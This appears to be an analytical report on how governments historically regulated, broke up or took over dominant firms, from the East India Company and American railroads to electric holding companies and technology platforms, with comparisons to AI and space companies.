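The East India Company was in one respect better protected than a modern technology company, because some of its supporters could vote in Parliament, whereas lobbyists cannot vote in Congress. Dalrymple reports that about 40% of MPs owned the company's shares, and Bogart counts between 57 and 101 MPs who represented its interests at various dates from 1784 to 1813. Dalrymple says the biggest technology companies now employ about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress.

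Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, make a narrower comparison between the chartered companies and SpaceX, which launched close to 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025. They think that the same pattern may apply to AI. They find five similarities:

- The company serves both commercial and national purposes.
- It operates where the law is unclear or hard to enforce.
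- It has a monopoly or something close to one.
- Public and private interests become mixed.
- Rivalry between states makes its government reluctant to restrain it.

They acknowledge that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but argue that a company can still gain power over its own government in the same way. This argument is more convincing than comparing company values with national output, because it explains why a government might tolerate a company it could legally restrain. Lord North's failed demands in 1781 are an example.

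Marcuzzi and Terzi also conclude that states tend to intervene only once the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The Dutch bankruptcy and the British takeover of 1858 fit this conclusion well. The British acts of 1813 and 1833 fit less well, because Parliament was responding to demands for free trade at dates it had set in advance. The Hudson's Bay Company, which they count as a supporting case, was still covering its costs when politicians acted because they feared what might happen later.

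The Hudson's Bay Company is also an exception to the argument that rivalry between states protects companies. Competition with France protected the East India Company because the company paid for the army that defended India. Competition with the United States worked against the Hudson's Bay Company because its empty territory looked open to American expansion. Rivalry seems to protect a company only while its government thinks the company is helping it compete.

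One of their proposals is to give a representative of the public interest a role in decisions at companies that control critical infrastructure. They cite the office of governor-general, introduced in 1773, as a precedent. It is a discouraging one, because Hastings, the first governor-general, argued that sovereignty in India should belong wholly to the company and continued to fight wars on his own authority.

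One proposed substitute for charter renewal is government purchasing, since the state can attach conditions to its contracts. This would restore only part of the power that renewal gave the state. An ordinary company has no renewal date, because its founders can incorporate it under general law without asking the government for a special privilege. To restrain it, the government usually has to win a lawsuit or pass a new law. The East India Company's monopoly also depended on a legal ban on competitors, which Parliament could lift. SpaceX's lead comes largely from reusable rockets and frequent launches, so the government has no such ban to lift.

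The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows the limits of a government's power as a customer. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Dalrymple thinks this shows that the American state "retains the whip hand". But Anthropic challenged the label in court, and the president's order did not take away its right to operate or to sell to other customers.

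## Railroads, electricity and telephones: regulation, break-up and takeover by statute

Congress has sometimes split whole industries faster than the courts have split single firms. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 gave banks a year and air mail carriers about six months to separate from other businesses. The largest break-up by statute, which split the companies that controlled most American electricity, took 17 years. Railroad regulation started even more slowly, as the first federal commission did not get the power to set rates until 19 years after it was created.

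A legislature can write a single rule that covers every firm in an industry, and the firms must then comply or persuade a court to strike it down.

### Railroads from 1871 to 1910

Many farmers in the American Midwest could ship their grain by only one railroad, which often charged them more for a short trip than it charged others for a longer trip on a route with competitors. In the 1870s, several states passed "Granger laws", named after a farmers' movement, which capped rates or set up commissions to do so. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877, but the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* describes the state commissions as ineffective, incompetent and even corrupt. In 1886 the Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders.

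That left nobody in charge of interstate rates. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887, after considering more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The Act required "reasonable and just" charges without defining them. It banned both secret discounts for favoured shippers and agreements between railroads to share traffic or earnings. It also created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these rules.

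The legal historian James Ely explains why the Act made little difference at first in an essay in Kearney, Speta and colleagues' *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*. A railroad could ignore the ICC's orders until the commission took it to court. The judges then heard the case afresh, including evidence that the railroad had never shown the commission, and the Supreme Court approved this practice in 1897. In another case that year, the Court ruled that the ICC could reject an unreasonable rate but not set a new one, because Congress had not clearly given it that power, so a railroad whose rate of 50 cents was rejected could try 49 cents.

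Justice John Marshall Harlan protested that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had lost the authority "to do anything of an effective character", according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*. The railroads won 15 of 16 Supreme Court cases about the commission's rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. In 1903 the ICC admitted that "such orders as it can make have no binding effect".

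Ely puts most of the blame on Congress, which could have answered the 1897 rulings with a one-line amendment but waited nine years. President Theodore Roosevelt pushed the Hepburn Act through in June 1906. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Railroad Regulation* describes hard resistance from the railroads and their allies in the Senate. The act let the ICC set a maximum rate after finding the existing one unreasonable at a hearing. The Mann–Elkins Act of 1910 let the commission suspend a proposed increase while it investigated, and extended its authority to telephone companies.

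The 1887 Act therefore took 19 years to become a working law, or 23 if a working law has to stop rate increases before they take effect. No public body had firm control over interstate rates until 35 years after the Illinois railroad commission of 1871. On paper, the ICC could forbid unreasonable rates from the start, so a forecaster who read only the Act would probably have recorded binding regulation about two decades too early.

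### How rate regulation works

A commission usually starts by calculating the revenue a company needs, which is its yearly costs plus a return on the rate base. The rate base is the value of the plant and equipment that investors have paid for, less depreciation. The formula is R = C + rB, where R is the allowed revenue, C the yearly costs, r the allowed rate of return and B the rate base.

Suppose an electric company has a rate base of $100 million and yearly costs of $23 million, including depreciation and taxes. If the commission allows a 7% return on the rate base, the company may collect $23 million + $7 million = $30 million a year. If it expects to sell 300 million kilowatt-hours that year, the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

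The company can raise that price by influencing any of the three numbers on the right of the formula. If it persuades the commission that its plant is worth $130 million, the return rises to $9.1 million and the price to 10.7 cents, even if nothing else changes. It can also pay inflated fees to a sister company and report them as costs. A commission with a small staff has to detect this in accounts that the company prepared.

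The courts made rate regulation harder. In 1898 the Supreme Court held that a regulated company was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of its property. This rule applied to the ICC because the Hepburn Act gave it no standard for setting rates, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*. But the value of a railroad depends on what it may charge, so the rule was partly circular. Companies and commissions argued about valuation for decades, until the Court stopped insisting on a particular method in 1944.

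### State electricity commissions

Cities were the first to regulate electric companies. The companies needed to run wires along public streets, and a city could set conditions, including prices, in return for a franchise. City regulation suited early power plants, which could only reach customers nearby. But by 1917, according to *Capture or contract* (Lyon and Wilson 2012), a plant of the most efficient size could serve about a third of an average state's population.

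Massachusetts began state regulation of electricity in 1887, and New York followed in 1905. Wisconsin and Georgia joined them in 1907, then three more states by 1910 and another 22 between 1911 and 1915. In total, 29 states began regulating electricity, 27 of them between 1907 and 1915.

These laws seem to have taken effect much sooner than the railroad law. Economists who study them usually assume that working regulation began three years after the statute. Lyon and Wilson tried other lags and found that three years fitted their data best, which gives the assumption some support but does not measure the lag directly.

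One likely reason for the speed is that many electric companies supported state regulation. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, had called for it as early as 1898. Regulation would protect companies like his from competitors and from cities that wanted to own the power supply. An industry's support makes a law easier to pass, but the law may then serve the industry more than the public.

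### Regulatory capture and the price of electricity

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, saw this possibility as early as 1892. He advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little.

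Economists mostly assumed that regulation kept utility prices down until 1962, when Stigler and Friedland tested this in *What Can Regulators Regulate*. They compared electricity prices across states in the early 1920s, when about a third of states still had no regulatory commission. After allowing for income, urbanization, fuel prices and hydroelectric power, they found that prices in regulated states were less than 5% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

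Stigler and Friedland's famous result was partly a mistake. In an essay reprinted by Chicago Booth Review (1993), the economist Sam Peltzman explains that they coded regulated states with a 10 instead of a 1 and used the wrong kind of logarithm. Both errors made the effect of regulation look smaller. When Peltzman reran the analysis on the original data, prices in regulated states were about a quarter lower and output was more than half higher, but the estimate was still so imprecise that chance could explain it.

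By then the study had prompted many others. A 1972 survey by William Jordan found that regulation had little effect on the prices of monopolies, such as electric companies, but tended to raise prices in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, such as trucking. Both findings would make sense if regulators were protecting producers. The electricity study also inspired Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation, according to ProMarket (2022).

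The theory depends on who finds it worthwhile to organize. If a rate decision moves $10 million from a million customers to one company, each customer loses $10 and will hardly notice, while the company has $10 million at stake and will hire lawyers. Politicians and regulators therefore hear mostly from the company, which can also offer campaign money or future jobs. Later versions of the theory, which Stigler came to accept, allowed regulators to serve several groups at once. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that the evidence in the 1971 article did not rule out the older view that regulators serve the public.

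The best evidence for regulatory capture in electricity is Jarrell's (1978) finding, in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, that the first states to regulate were those where power companies competed and prices were already low. Prices and profits in those states then rose relative to other states. An article from the Cato Institute describes the same interpretation, in which cities had granted overlapping franchises and state regulation let companies escape the resulting competition. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, likewise concluded from price data over time that regulators step in when falling prices threaten profits.

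Jarrell's finding also casts doubt on Peltzman's correction. If states where electricity was already cheap adopted regulation first, a comparison of states in the 1920s would show lower prices in the regulated ones even if regulation had not lowered them.

The rise in relative prices has a more favourable explanation. City officials sometimes threatened to license a competitor unless a company paid a bribe, and some cities could cut rates after a company had built its plant, so investors may have held back. If state commissions treated companies more fairly, somewhat higher prices could have paid for power plants that the public needed.

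Lyon and Wilson devised a test to separate the two explanations. A captured regulator lets a company charge more and sell less, so the company needs fewer new plants. A fairer regulator gives investors confidence, so the company builds more. Using census data for 1902 to 1937, they found that companies under state regulation built less. Under city regulation, private generating capacity typically more than doubled over five years. Under state regulation, it grew by about 51 percentage points less in a state with average urban growth.

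Their result supports the theory of regulatory capture, but the size of the effect is doubtful. It was close to zero until they allowed for fixed differences between states or let the effect vary with urban growth. Their preferred estimates also imply that, without state regulation, California would have had almost three times as much capacity in 1937 as it did, which is hard to believe. Some of the slowdown they attribute to regulation may have occurred because networks were nearing completion.

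All 29 early commissions count as formal constraints on the companies in their states. Fifty years of research have not established that these constraints were effective, and the evidence slightly favors the view that the companies gained from them.

### The break-up of the electric holding companies

State commissions also could not regulate companies that operated across many states. By the early 1930s, 15 holding companies controlled 80% of the country's electricity generation, according to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1952). A holding company owns shares in other companies instead of running a business itself. These 15 owned other holding companies, sometimes in several layers.

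Holding companies let investors control utilities with very little money. Suppose a power company has $100 million in assets and raised three-quarters of the money from bonds and non-voting shares. The voting shares are worth the other $25 million, so half of them cost $12.5 million. A holding company can buy that half with money raised in the same way, so half of its own voting shares cost about $1.6 million. Adding one more holding company brings the cost of control below $200,000. The SEC's *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) reports that in 1931 the common shareholders who controlled five real systems held stock worth less than 1% of the systems' assets.

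The holding companies also sold engineering and management services to their own power companies, in some cases at profits of 50% to over 300% of cost. State commissions counted these fees as costs when they set rates, so customers paid them. The holding companies' heavy borrowing was also dangerous, and 53 of them went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936.

The FTC began investigating the utility industry in 1928, and its record eventually filled 101 volumes. Sponsors introduced the Public Utility Holding Company bill on 6 February 1935, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 26 August, 201 days later. The break-up rule, which opponents called the "death sentence", survived one Senate ballot by a single vote. The House replaced it with a version that would have regulated the holding companies but left them intact. Companies organized a mass telegram campaign to Congress, and a Senate inquiry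 found that some telegrams carried the names of people who had never agreed to send them.

The compromise that passed kept a slightly softer break-up rule in Section 11, which had two main parts:

- Each registered holding company had to limit itself to one integrated system, meaning connected utilities in a single region, plus closely related businesses. It could keep a further system only under strict conditions.
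- Each also had to remove unnecessary layers of companies and distribute voting power fairly among its investors.

Companies that operated mainly within one state could get an exemption, because a state commission could regulate them. In *The Simplification of Holding Company Systems*, Burns (1938) told a meeting of lawyers that the section was meant to reorganize the industry geographically as well as simplify its finances.

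Most of the holding companies refused to register and challenged the law. The government chose to defend the registration requirement first because it was much less controversial than the break-up rule. Some companies registered before the Supreme Court ruled. Time's *The Government's Week* (1938) reported a sudden rush to register, including one company with $570 million in assets. The Court upheld registration a few weeks later, in March 1938. The SEC then asked the companies for their own break-up plans, and most proposed the mildest reading of Section 11, according to Time. By the SEC's account, the work began in earnest in 1940. The Supreme Court didn't uphold the break-up rule until 1946, after many companies had started to comply.

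Letting each company draft its own plan saved the SEC much work. Cities Service kept its oil and gas business and gave up its utilities, while Electric Bond and Share sought to become an investment company. The SEC reviewed each plan for fairness to the classes of investors, and a court could then enforce the plan. Disputes between those investors caused much of the delay. One subsidiary of Electric Bond and Share filed a plan in 1944 and had to file a new one in 1951.

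By June 1952 the SEC had supervised 214 holding companies, of which 57 remained. The registered systems had fully divested 761 companies with $10.6 billion in assets, and their share of the country's privately owned electric plant had fallen to about 30%. The SEC said this was probably the only time a major American industry had been reorganized so completely within 12 years.

The SEC was describing its own work, and its figures need two adjustments. Of the 157 holding companies that had left its supervision, 67 had dissolved but 41 had only obtained exemptions, so the number broken up was well below 157. The 12-year figure counts from 1940, but the break-up took 17 years from the signing of the Act and 24 from the start of the FTC's inquiry.

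The law still broke up companies on a much larger scale than the courts did. Kovacic counted 34 lawsuits that ended in substantial divestiture in about a century, whereas this one law dissolved almost twice as many holding companies in 17 years. These break-ups were easier than those in most of the lawsuits because the holding companies, like Standard Oil, were collections of separate businesses.

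The rest of the Act stayed in force long after the break-up. The SEC recommended repeal in the early 1980s, but Congress did not act for more than twenty years, and the repeal took effect in February 2006 (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006, *PUHCA's Gone*).

### Banks, airlines and coal railroads

The **Banking Act of June 1933**, often called Glass–Steagall, gave commercial banks one year to separate from companies that mainly dealt in securities. J.P. Morgan & Co. chose to remain a commercial bank, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley in 1935. The deadline was easier to meet than it looks because the two largest New York banks had already announced in March 1933 that they would give up their securities businesses.

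The **Air Mail Act of June 1934** barred companies with air mail contracts from owning aircraft manufacturers, or being owned by them, after the end of that year. Roosevelt had cancelled the existing contracts in February over claims of collusion. The largest group, United Aircraft and Transport, split into an airline, United, and two manufacturers, one of them Boeing. The airlines could hardly refuse, since most depended on mail contracts that only the government could award.

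An earlier separation was much less successful. Starting in 1908, a clause in the Hepburn Act forbade railroads to carry goods they had produced themselves. It was aimed at railroads that owned coal mines. In 1909 the Supreme Court read the clause so narrowly that a railroad could comply by owning shares in a company that held the mines. The government then had to bring monopolization suits against some of the same railroads, and the one against the Reading lasted until 1920.

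| Law | Passed | When it worked | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act | Feb 1887 | ICC could set maximum rates, Jun 1906 | 19 |
| State electricity laws | Mostly 1907–1915 | Estimated from later data | About 3 |
| Banking Act | Jun 1933 | Deadline for separation, Jun 1934 | 1 |
| Air Mail Act | Jun 1934 | Deadline for separation, Dec 1934 | 0.5 |
| Public Utility Holding Company Act | Aug 1935 | Break-up largely complete, 1952 | 17 |

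For comparison, the four famous lawsuits that ended in divestiture took a median of seven years from filing to completion. The two fastest laws required firms to separate two easily distinguished businesses by a set date. The 1935 Act had an agency apply a standard to each company in turn, which took longer than most lawsuits but covered far more firms.

These delays only begin once a law has passed, and most bills fail. The 150 bills before the Interstate Commerce Act are a poor denominator because many repeated each other. Two-year Congresses are a better unit, and about ten met before one produced a law. The railroad case is well known because it ended in a law, so even one in ten is too high a rate for a typical proposal. A forecaster counting AI bills in Congress has to make the same correction.

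The successes are also clustered in time. Congress passed the banking, air mail and utility laws within 27 months during the Depression, and it has passed few like them since. One of those few was a 1956 law that made bank holding companies sell most of their other businesses. A constant yearly rate would overstate the chance of such a law in an ordinary year and understate it in a crisis.

### Wartime takeovers

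The US government took control of the **railroads** on 28 December 1917, two days after President Woodrow Wilson issued a proclamation announcing the decision. An army funding law of August 1916 already allowed the president to take over transport in wartime. After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads tried to coordinate traffic voluntarily, but by winter freight cars had jammed the eastern ports.

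Congress settled the terms in March 1918, almost three months after the takeover. The owners kept their property and received a yearly rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government had to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. The railroad unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress rejected the idea and gave the lines back on 1 March 1920, after 26 months. It guaranteed the companies' income for another six months and let the ICC set minimum as well as maximum rates.

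The **telephone and telegraph companies** followed in 1918. Congress authorized the takeover on 16 July, Wilson ordered it on 22 July, and the Post Office took control ten days later. Fighting ended in November, but the Post Office kept control of the companies until the end of July 1919.

AT&T benefited from the year of public control. The government agreed to cover its interest and dividends, and the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, approved higher rates, some over the objections of state regulators. The Supreme Court upheld his power to do so. Burleson had long wanted the government to own the telephone system, but the higher rates made public control unpopular.

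Both takeovers meet the definition of a public takeover and happened far faster than any lawsuit. But neither was meant to reduce a dominant firm's power, and AT&T was no weaker afterwards. Anyone forecasting that a government will "take over" a company should therefore specify whether a temporary arrangement that pays the owners would count.

The speed also depended on having a statute in place. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without clear authority from Congress. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after his order.

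### Britain's telephone company

In 1912 Britain permanently nationalized its main telephone company, the National Telephone Company, which had known for decades that this might happen. A court had ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a kind of telegraph, and the Post Office already had a monopoly on telegraphs. The Post Office chose to license private companies, and the licences were due to expire at the end of 1911. In the meantime, the National Telephone Company bought most of its competitors.

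The British Post Office took over the National Telephone Company's long-distance lines in 1896. In 1905 it agreed to buy the rest of the company's plant when the licence ended, with a tribunal to set the price if the two sides could not agree. It took control on 1 January 1912. The company asked for about £21 million, and the tribunal awarded £12.5 million, roughly 60% of the claim.

As with the East India Company's charter, the state could let the licence run out, but this meant waiting 31 years, during which the company had less and less reason to invest in equipment it would soon have to sell. The network stayed in public ownership until 1984, when the government sold just over half of British Telecom to private investors.

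## What prompted governments to act

Governments tolerated most dominant firms for decades before acting against them. Their fastest actions mostly followed wars, crashes or scandals. A list of government actions overstates the effect of these events because it leaves out crises that changed little. Adding just five of those lowers the share of crises that led to a break-up from a half to about a quarter.

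### Three waves of American suits

Most American monopolization suits came in three waves, in 1904–1920, 1937–1956 and 1969–1982. Kovacic traces each wave to a period of lax enforcement, events that discredited business, and an appealing theory for breaking firms up.

The evidence for lax enforcement is strongest for the first wave. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the Sugar Trust keep 98% of the country's refining capacity, reasoning that manufacturing was not commerce. Two years later it outlawed a price-fixing agreement. Businessmen concluded that they could buy their rivals but not fix prices with them, and about 3,000 firms disappeared in mergers between 1897 and 1904. The government later sued several of the large firms that these mergers created. The second wave followed the 1920s, when enforcement was also lax and there was another merger boom.

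Lax enforcement, as an explanation, fits the third wave least well, as Kovacic admits. He cites a historian who considered antitrust enforcement under President Eisenhower vigorous. His evidence of laxity is that the government rarely challenged firms that were already dominant, and that a merger boom in the 1960s created huge conglomerates. Most of those mergers joined companies in unrelated businesses, so they did little to increase any firm's power in a single market. If this is enough to call enforcement lax, few periods would not qualify.

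Events that discredited business are easier to find. Ida Tarbell published an exposé of Standard Oil in 1904, the Depression turned many people against large companies, and Ralph Nader's consumer campaigns did the same in the 1960s. Kovacic also gauges public feeling by what Congress did. Congress seriously considered laws against concentration in the 1890s, 1910s, 1930s, 1950s and 1970s, which roughly matches the timing of the suits.

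Anger at dominant firms did not always produce a law. After oil prices jumped, 45 senators voted in 1975 to split up the largest oil companies. A similar bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by eight votes to seven in 1976, but one of the eight said he would oppose it on the floor, and it never reached the full Senate. A bill to restructure seven major industries did not even get a subcommittee vote.

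The theory behind the first wave came from Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who advised Woodrow Wilson. Brandeis believed that no American monopoly owed its position to efficiency alone, so breaking one up would lose little. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists at the University of Chicago, which later became known for the opposite view, also wanted to break up large firms. Before the third wave, a task force appointed by President Johnson proposed restructuring whole industries.

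The timing of these theories fits poorly with Kovacic's account. By his own description, most economists were indifferent or hostile to the Sherman Act at first, and a widely accepted case for break-ups emerged only in the 1910s. By then the government had sued Standard Oil and American Tobacco. In 1974, the year the government sued AT&T, a conference at Airlie House in Virginia brought together research that undermined the case for break-ups. A good theory may help sustain a wave, but the first wave started without one, and AT&T's break-up went ahead as support for the theory was collapsing.

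### Kovacic's forecast

Kovacic published his account in 1989, when monopolization suits were rare, and predicted a fourth wave of them, probably limited, by the end of the century. He thought the lax enforcement of the 1980s had already met one condition for it, and that the next crisis or scandal would provoke the anger. Possible targets included airlines and cable television. He saw little reason to expect better results than in earlier waves, partly because the agencies struggled to keep skilled lawyers and neglected remedies until after they had won.

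His pessimism about results has been the most accurate part of his forecast, since none of the big technology suits has yet led to a lasting break-up. His timing was less accurate. The 1998 suit against Microsoft hardly counts as a wave on its own, and the main cluster of suits began in 2020, twenty years after his deadline.

Kovacic's conditions don't explain that timing well either. The Microsoft suit came during an economic boom. By the crash of 2008, the Justice Department had filed no new monopolization cases for eight years, so both lax enforcement and public anger were present. Yet the next suit on the scale of Microsoft's came only in 2020. His account could still be right if the condition missing in 2008 was a theory, since Brandeis's ideas became popular again only in the late 2010s. But that explanation is much easier to give afterwards than to use in a forecast.

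A cruder method would have done about as well. The two earlier lulls lasted 17 and 13 years, and adding their average of 15 to 1982 gives 1997, one year before the Microsoft suit. This method would also have failed to predict the long wait for the next cluster. Kovacic's conditions may help a forecaster judge whether suits are becoming more likely, but they are little help in predicting the date.

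### The triggers compared

The table below includes constraints outside antitrust law and assigns each case one main trigger. The wait is the time from the triggering event to the first binding constraint. Where rivals' complaints have no clear starting date, the wait starts at the government's suit, so the figure is a minimum.

In 2018, reporters revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper credits this scandal with helping the European Union's competition commissioner push through the Digital Markets Act (interview with Grossmann, 2026, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*).

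| Trigger | Firm or industry | Event | First binding constraint | Wait in years | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or revolt | East India Company | Indian uprising, 1857 | Crown rule, 1858 | 1 | Law |
| War or revolt | US railroads | Entry into war, Apr 1917 | Takeover, Dec 1917 | Under 1 | Executive |
| War or revolt | US telephones | Entry into war, Apr 1917 | Takeover, Aug 1918 | 1 | Executive |
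| Financial crash | East India Company | Banking crisis, 1772 | Regulating Act, 1773 | 1 | Law |
| Financial crash | US banks | Crash, 1929 | Banking Act, 1933 | 4 | Law |
| Financial crash | Electric holding companies | Crash, 1929 | Holding Company Act, 1935 | 6 | Law |
| Financial crash | Alcoa | Crash, 1929 | Final judgment, 1950 | 21 | Court |
| Scandal or disaster | East India Company | Hastings dispute, 1782 | India Act, 1784 | 2 | Law |
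| Scandal or disaster | Standard Oil | Tarbell's exposé, 1904 | Break-up upheld, 1911 | 7 | Court |
| Scandal or disaster | Air mail carriers | Collusion claims, Feb 1934 | Air Mail Act, Jun 1934 | Under 1 | Law |
| Scandal or disaster | Technology platforms in the EU | Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Duties under the new Act, 2024 | 6 | Law |
| Complaints by rivals or customers | US railroads | Farmers' protests, by 1871 | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | 16 | Law |
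| Complaints by rivals or customers | East India Company | Merchants' petitions | Loss of India monopoly, 1813 | Unclear | Law |
| Complaints by rivals or customers | AT&T | Complaints before the 1974 suit | Settlement, 1982 | Over 7 | Court |
| Complaints by rivals or customers | Microsoft | Complaints before the 1998 suit | Settlement approved, 2002 | Over 4 | Court |
| Fiscal need | East India Company | Crown's need for a loan | Monopoly given to a rival, 1698 | Unclear | Law |
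| Change of government | IBM | Johnson's departure, Jan 1969 | None; suit dropped, 1982 | – | Court |

Governments were most consistently quick to act after war or revolt, with all three constraints arriving within about 16 months. The wait varied much more after crashes and scandals, from four months for the air mail carriers to 21 years for Alcoa. Governments were slow to act on complaints by rivals or customers in every case where the wait can be dated.

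The route the government took explains much of this variation. Of the ten constraints that came through a law or an executive order and have a measurable wait, six took two years or less. All five court cases took at least four years. A crisis can speed up legislation but does little to speed up a trial. The 1929 crash led to a banking law in under four years, while a final judgment against Alcoa came two decades after the crash.

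Governments that needed money more often bargained with the firm than constrained it, as in most of the East India Company's eighteenth-century charter renewals. Changes of government more often ended actions than started them. Harding's incoming administration wound down the first wave of suits, Reagan's dropped the IBM case, and George W. Bush's stopped seeking Microsoft's break-up. IBM is the only case the table lists under change of government, and an outgoing administration filed that suit.

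Many of these cases had several causes. The FTC's inquiry into electric utilities, for example, began before the crash. The banking crisis of 1772 made lenders, above all the Bank of England, reluctant to extend credit to the East India Company. Marcuzzi and Terzi report that leading figures thought the company's collapse would ruin the empire, which helped it get a rescue but also made it dependent on Parliament. Five of the table's 17 rows concern the company, so the table contains much less independent evidence than its length suggests. The Chinese campaign against Alibaba fits none of the six triggers, since it followed a speech in which Alibaba's founder criticized regulators.

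### Crises that changed little

A table of government actions can show how often a crisis came before an action. A forecaster usually needs to know how likely a crisis is to lead to an action, which requires a list of crises, whether or not action followed.

The crash and scandal rows in the table come from six separate events, in 1772, 1782, 1904, 1929, 1934 and 2018. All six led to a formal constraint, but only because the table is limited to events that did. Three of them (1904, 1929 and 1934) led to a break-up.

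At least five other crises involved dominant firms that survived them in one piece:

- In 1693 a parliamentary inquiry found that the East India Company had been bribing politicians with its own shares. According to Marcuzzi and Terzi, Parliament considered putting the company under government control, but nearly a quarter of MPs held its stock and the proposal failed. The company lost its monopoly five years later, but to a higher bidder.
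- The oil price shock of 1973 led to federal price controls, but Congress did not split the oil companies and the FTC's case against them collapsed.
- The financial crisis of 2008 led to the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which restricted American banks' trading on their own account but left the largest banks whole.
- In 2013 Edward Snowden, a US intelligence contractor, revealed how much user data American technology companies were sharing with intelligence agencies. Congress passed no general privacy law in response.
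- In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately in the late 1970s, while the company later stressed the uncertainty. No national climate law followed from the scandal.

Counting only what happened in each firm's home country, the combined figures are:

| Events | Number | Any formal constraint | Break-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the trigger table | 6 | 6 (100%) | 3 (50%) |
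| Added crises | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 11 | 8 (73%) | 3 (27%) |

The Cambridge Analytica scandal still counts as leading to a constraint under this rule because California passed a privacy law in 2018. The list excludes Enron, WorldCom and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX because those companies collapsed, leaving no dominant firm to constrain.

Dodd–Frank placed a binding constraint on banks within two years of the 2008 crisis, though people often say nothing happened to the firms responsible. Britain went further. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how the British government imposed harsh structural reforms on large banks, which then stopped defending their common interests and lobbied separately. The reforms made the banks put ordinary retail banking in a separate subsidiary, though the same group could still own both parts. Counting this separation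 as a break-up would raise the rate from 27% to 36%.

The corrected rates are probably still too high, because people forget scandals that had no consequences. Adding ten such scandals would reduce the share of events with any formal constraint from 73% to 38%, and the share with a break-up from 27% to 14%. Culpepper's co-author Taeku Lee, who believes scandals can bring reform, told Grossmann that if researchers pooled every possible scandal, the effect "might not be that big".

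None of these rates measures how much a crisis raises the chance of action, because that would require a comparison with similar firms in calm periods. Governments do sometimes break up firms without a crisis, as happened with AT&T.

### When business loses

Public attention can defeat a well-organized industry. Culpepper's *Quiet politics and business power* (2011) examined the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Voters rarely cared about these rules, so political parties mostly ignored them and organized managers got to write them. Culpepper's main conclusion, stated in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), is that business loses influence over an issue as the public comes to care more about it.

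Smith reached a similar conclusion in *American Business and Political Power*, a systematic study of American lawmaking after the Second World War. He found that companies, even when united, lose legislative battles unless the public supports them. The issues that unite companies, such as taxes and air pollution, also attract the most news coverage.

The passage of Dodd–Frank shows how this can work. In 2010 a Senate committee questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs about emails in which employees disparaged investments the bank was selling to its clients. Culpepper and Lee argue in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearings gave the press a clear story about a complicated subject. Republican senators still disliked the bill, but they did not want to defend Goldman on television, and they gave up their filibuster within days.

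Researchers have tested the effect of scandals on public opinion more rigorously than their effect on laws. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed people in six rich democracies in 2020 and randomly assigned them news articles to read. Some read about a scandal at a large bank in their country, while a control group read routine news about a non-bank company. The researchers then measured support for bank regulation on a five-point scale.

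Five versions of the scandal article raised support by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. The effect was statistically significant in the combined sample and in four of the countries individually, but not in Britain or Switzerland. It appeared again in a later round with different scandals. Adding an individual victim's story made no clear difference, though Lee had expected such stories to be more persuasive.

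The experiment provides good evidence that scandal coverage changes opinions modestly, but it did not test whether that change leads to laws. The evidence for that step comes mainly from case studies, which are more open to the selection problem that affects the trigger table. Culpepper and Lee do include failures, which suggest two reasons why some scandals have little effect.

Political polarization is one reason scandals do not always lead to regulation. When people in Britain, France and Germany read about Exxon's climate research, they wanted more climate regulation. In the United States, the same story increased support for regulation among Democrats but not Republicans. After FTX collapsed, left-leaning American media mostly blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning media blamed the founder's morals. Americans largely agreed that he was guilty of fraud but disagreed about what the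 government should do.

The other reason is the lack of a bill ready to pass. When Snowden's revelations appeared, a privacy law was already before the European Parliament, where lobbyists had been weakening it. Public anger helped turn it into the world's strictest privacy law. The Obama administration was only beginning to discuss one. By the time it had a proposal, consultations with technology companies had weakened the plan so much that privacy advocates no longer supported it. As with Kovacic's point about theories, reformers need a plan before public attention fades.

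Business sometimes wins even when the public is paying attention. Swiss voters overruled companies on executive pay, but they rejected an inheritance tax after business associations warned that it would destroy small firms. Hungary's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks after the financial crisis while continuing to favour the German carmakers its economy depended on. Public anger may therefore be less of a threat to firms that the government considers essential to growth.

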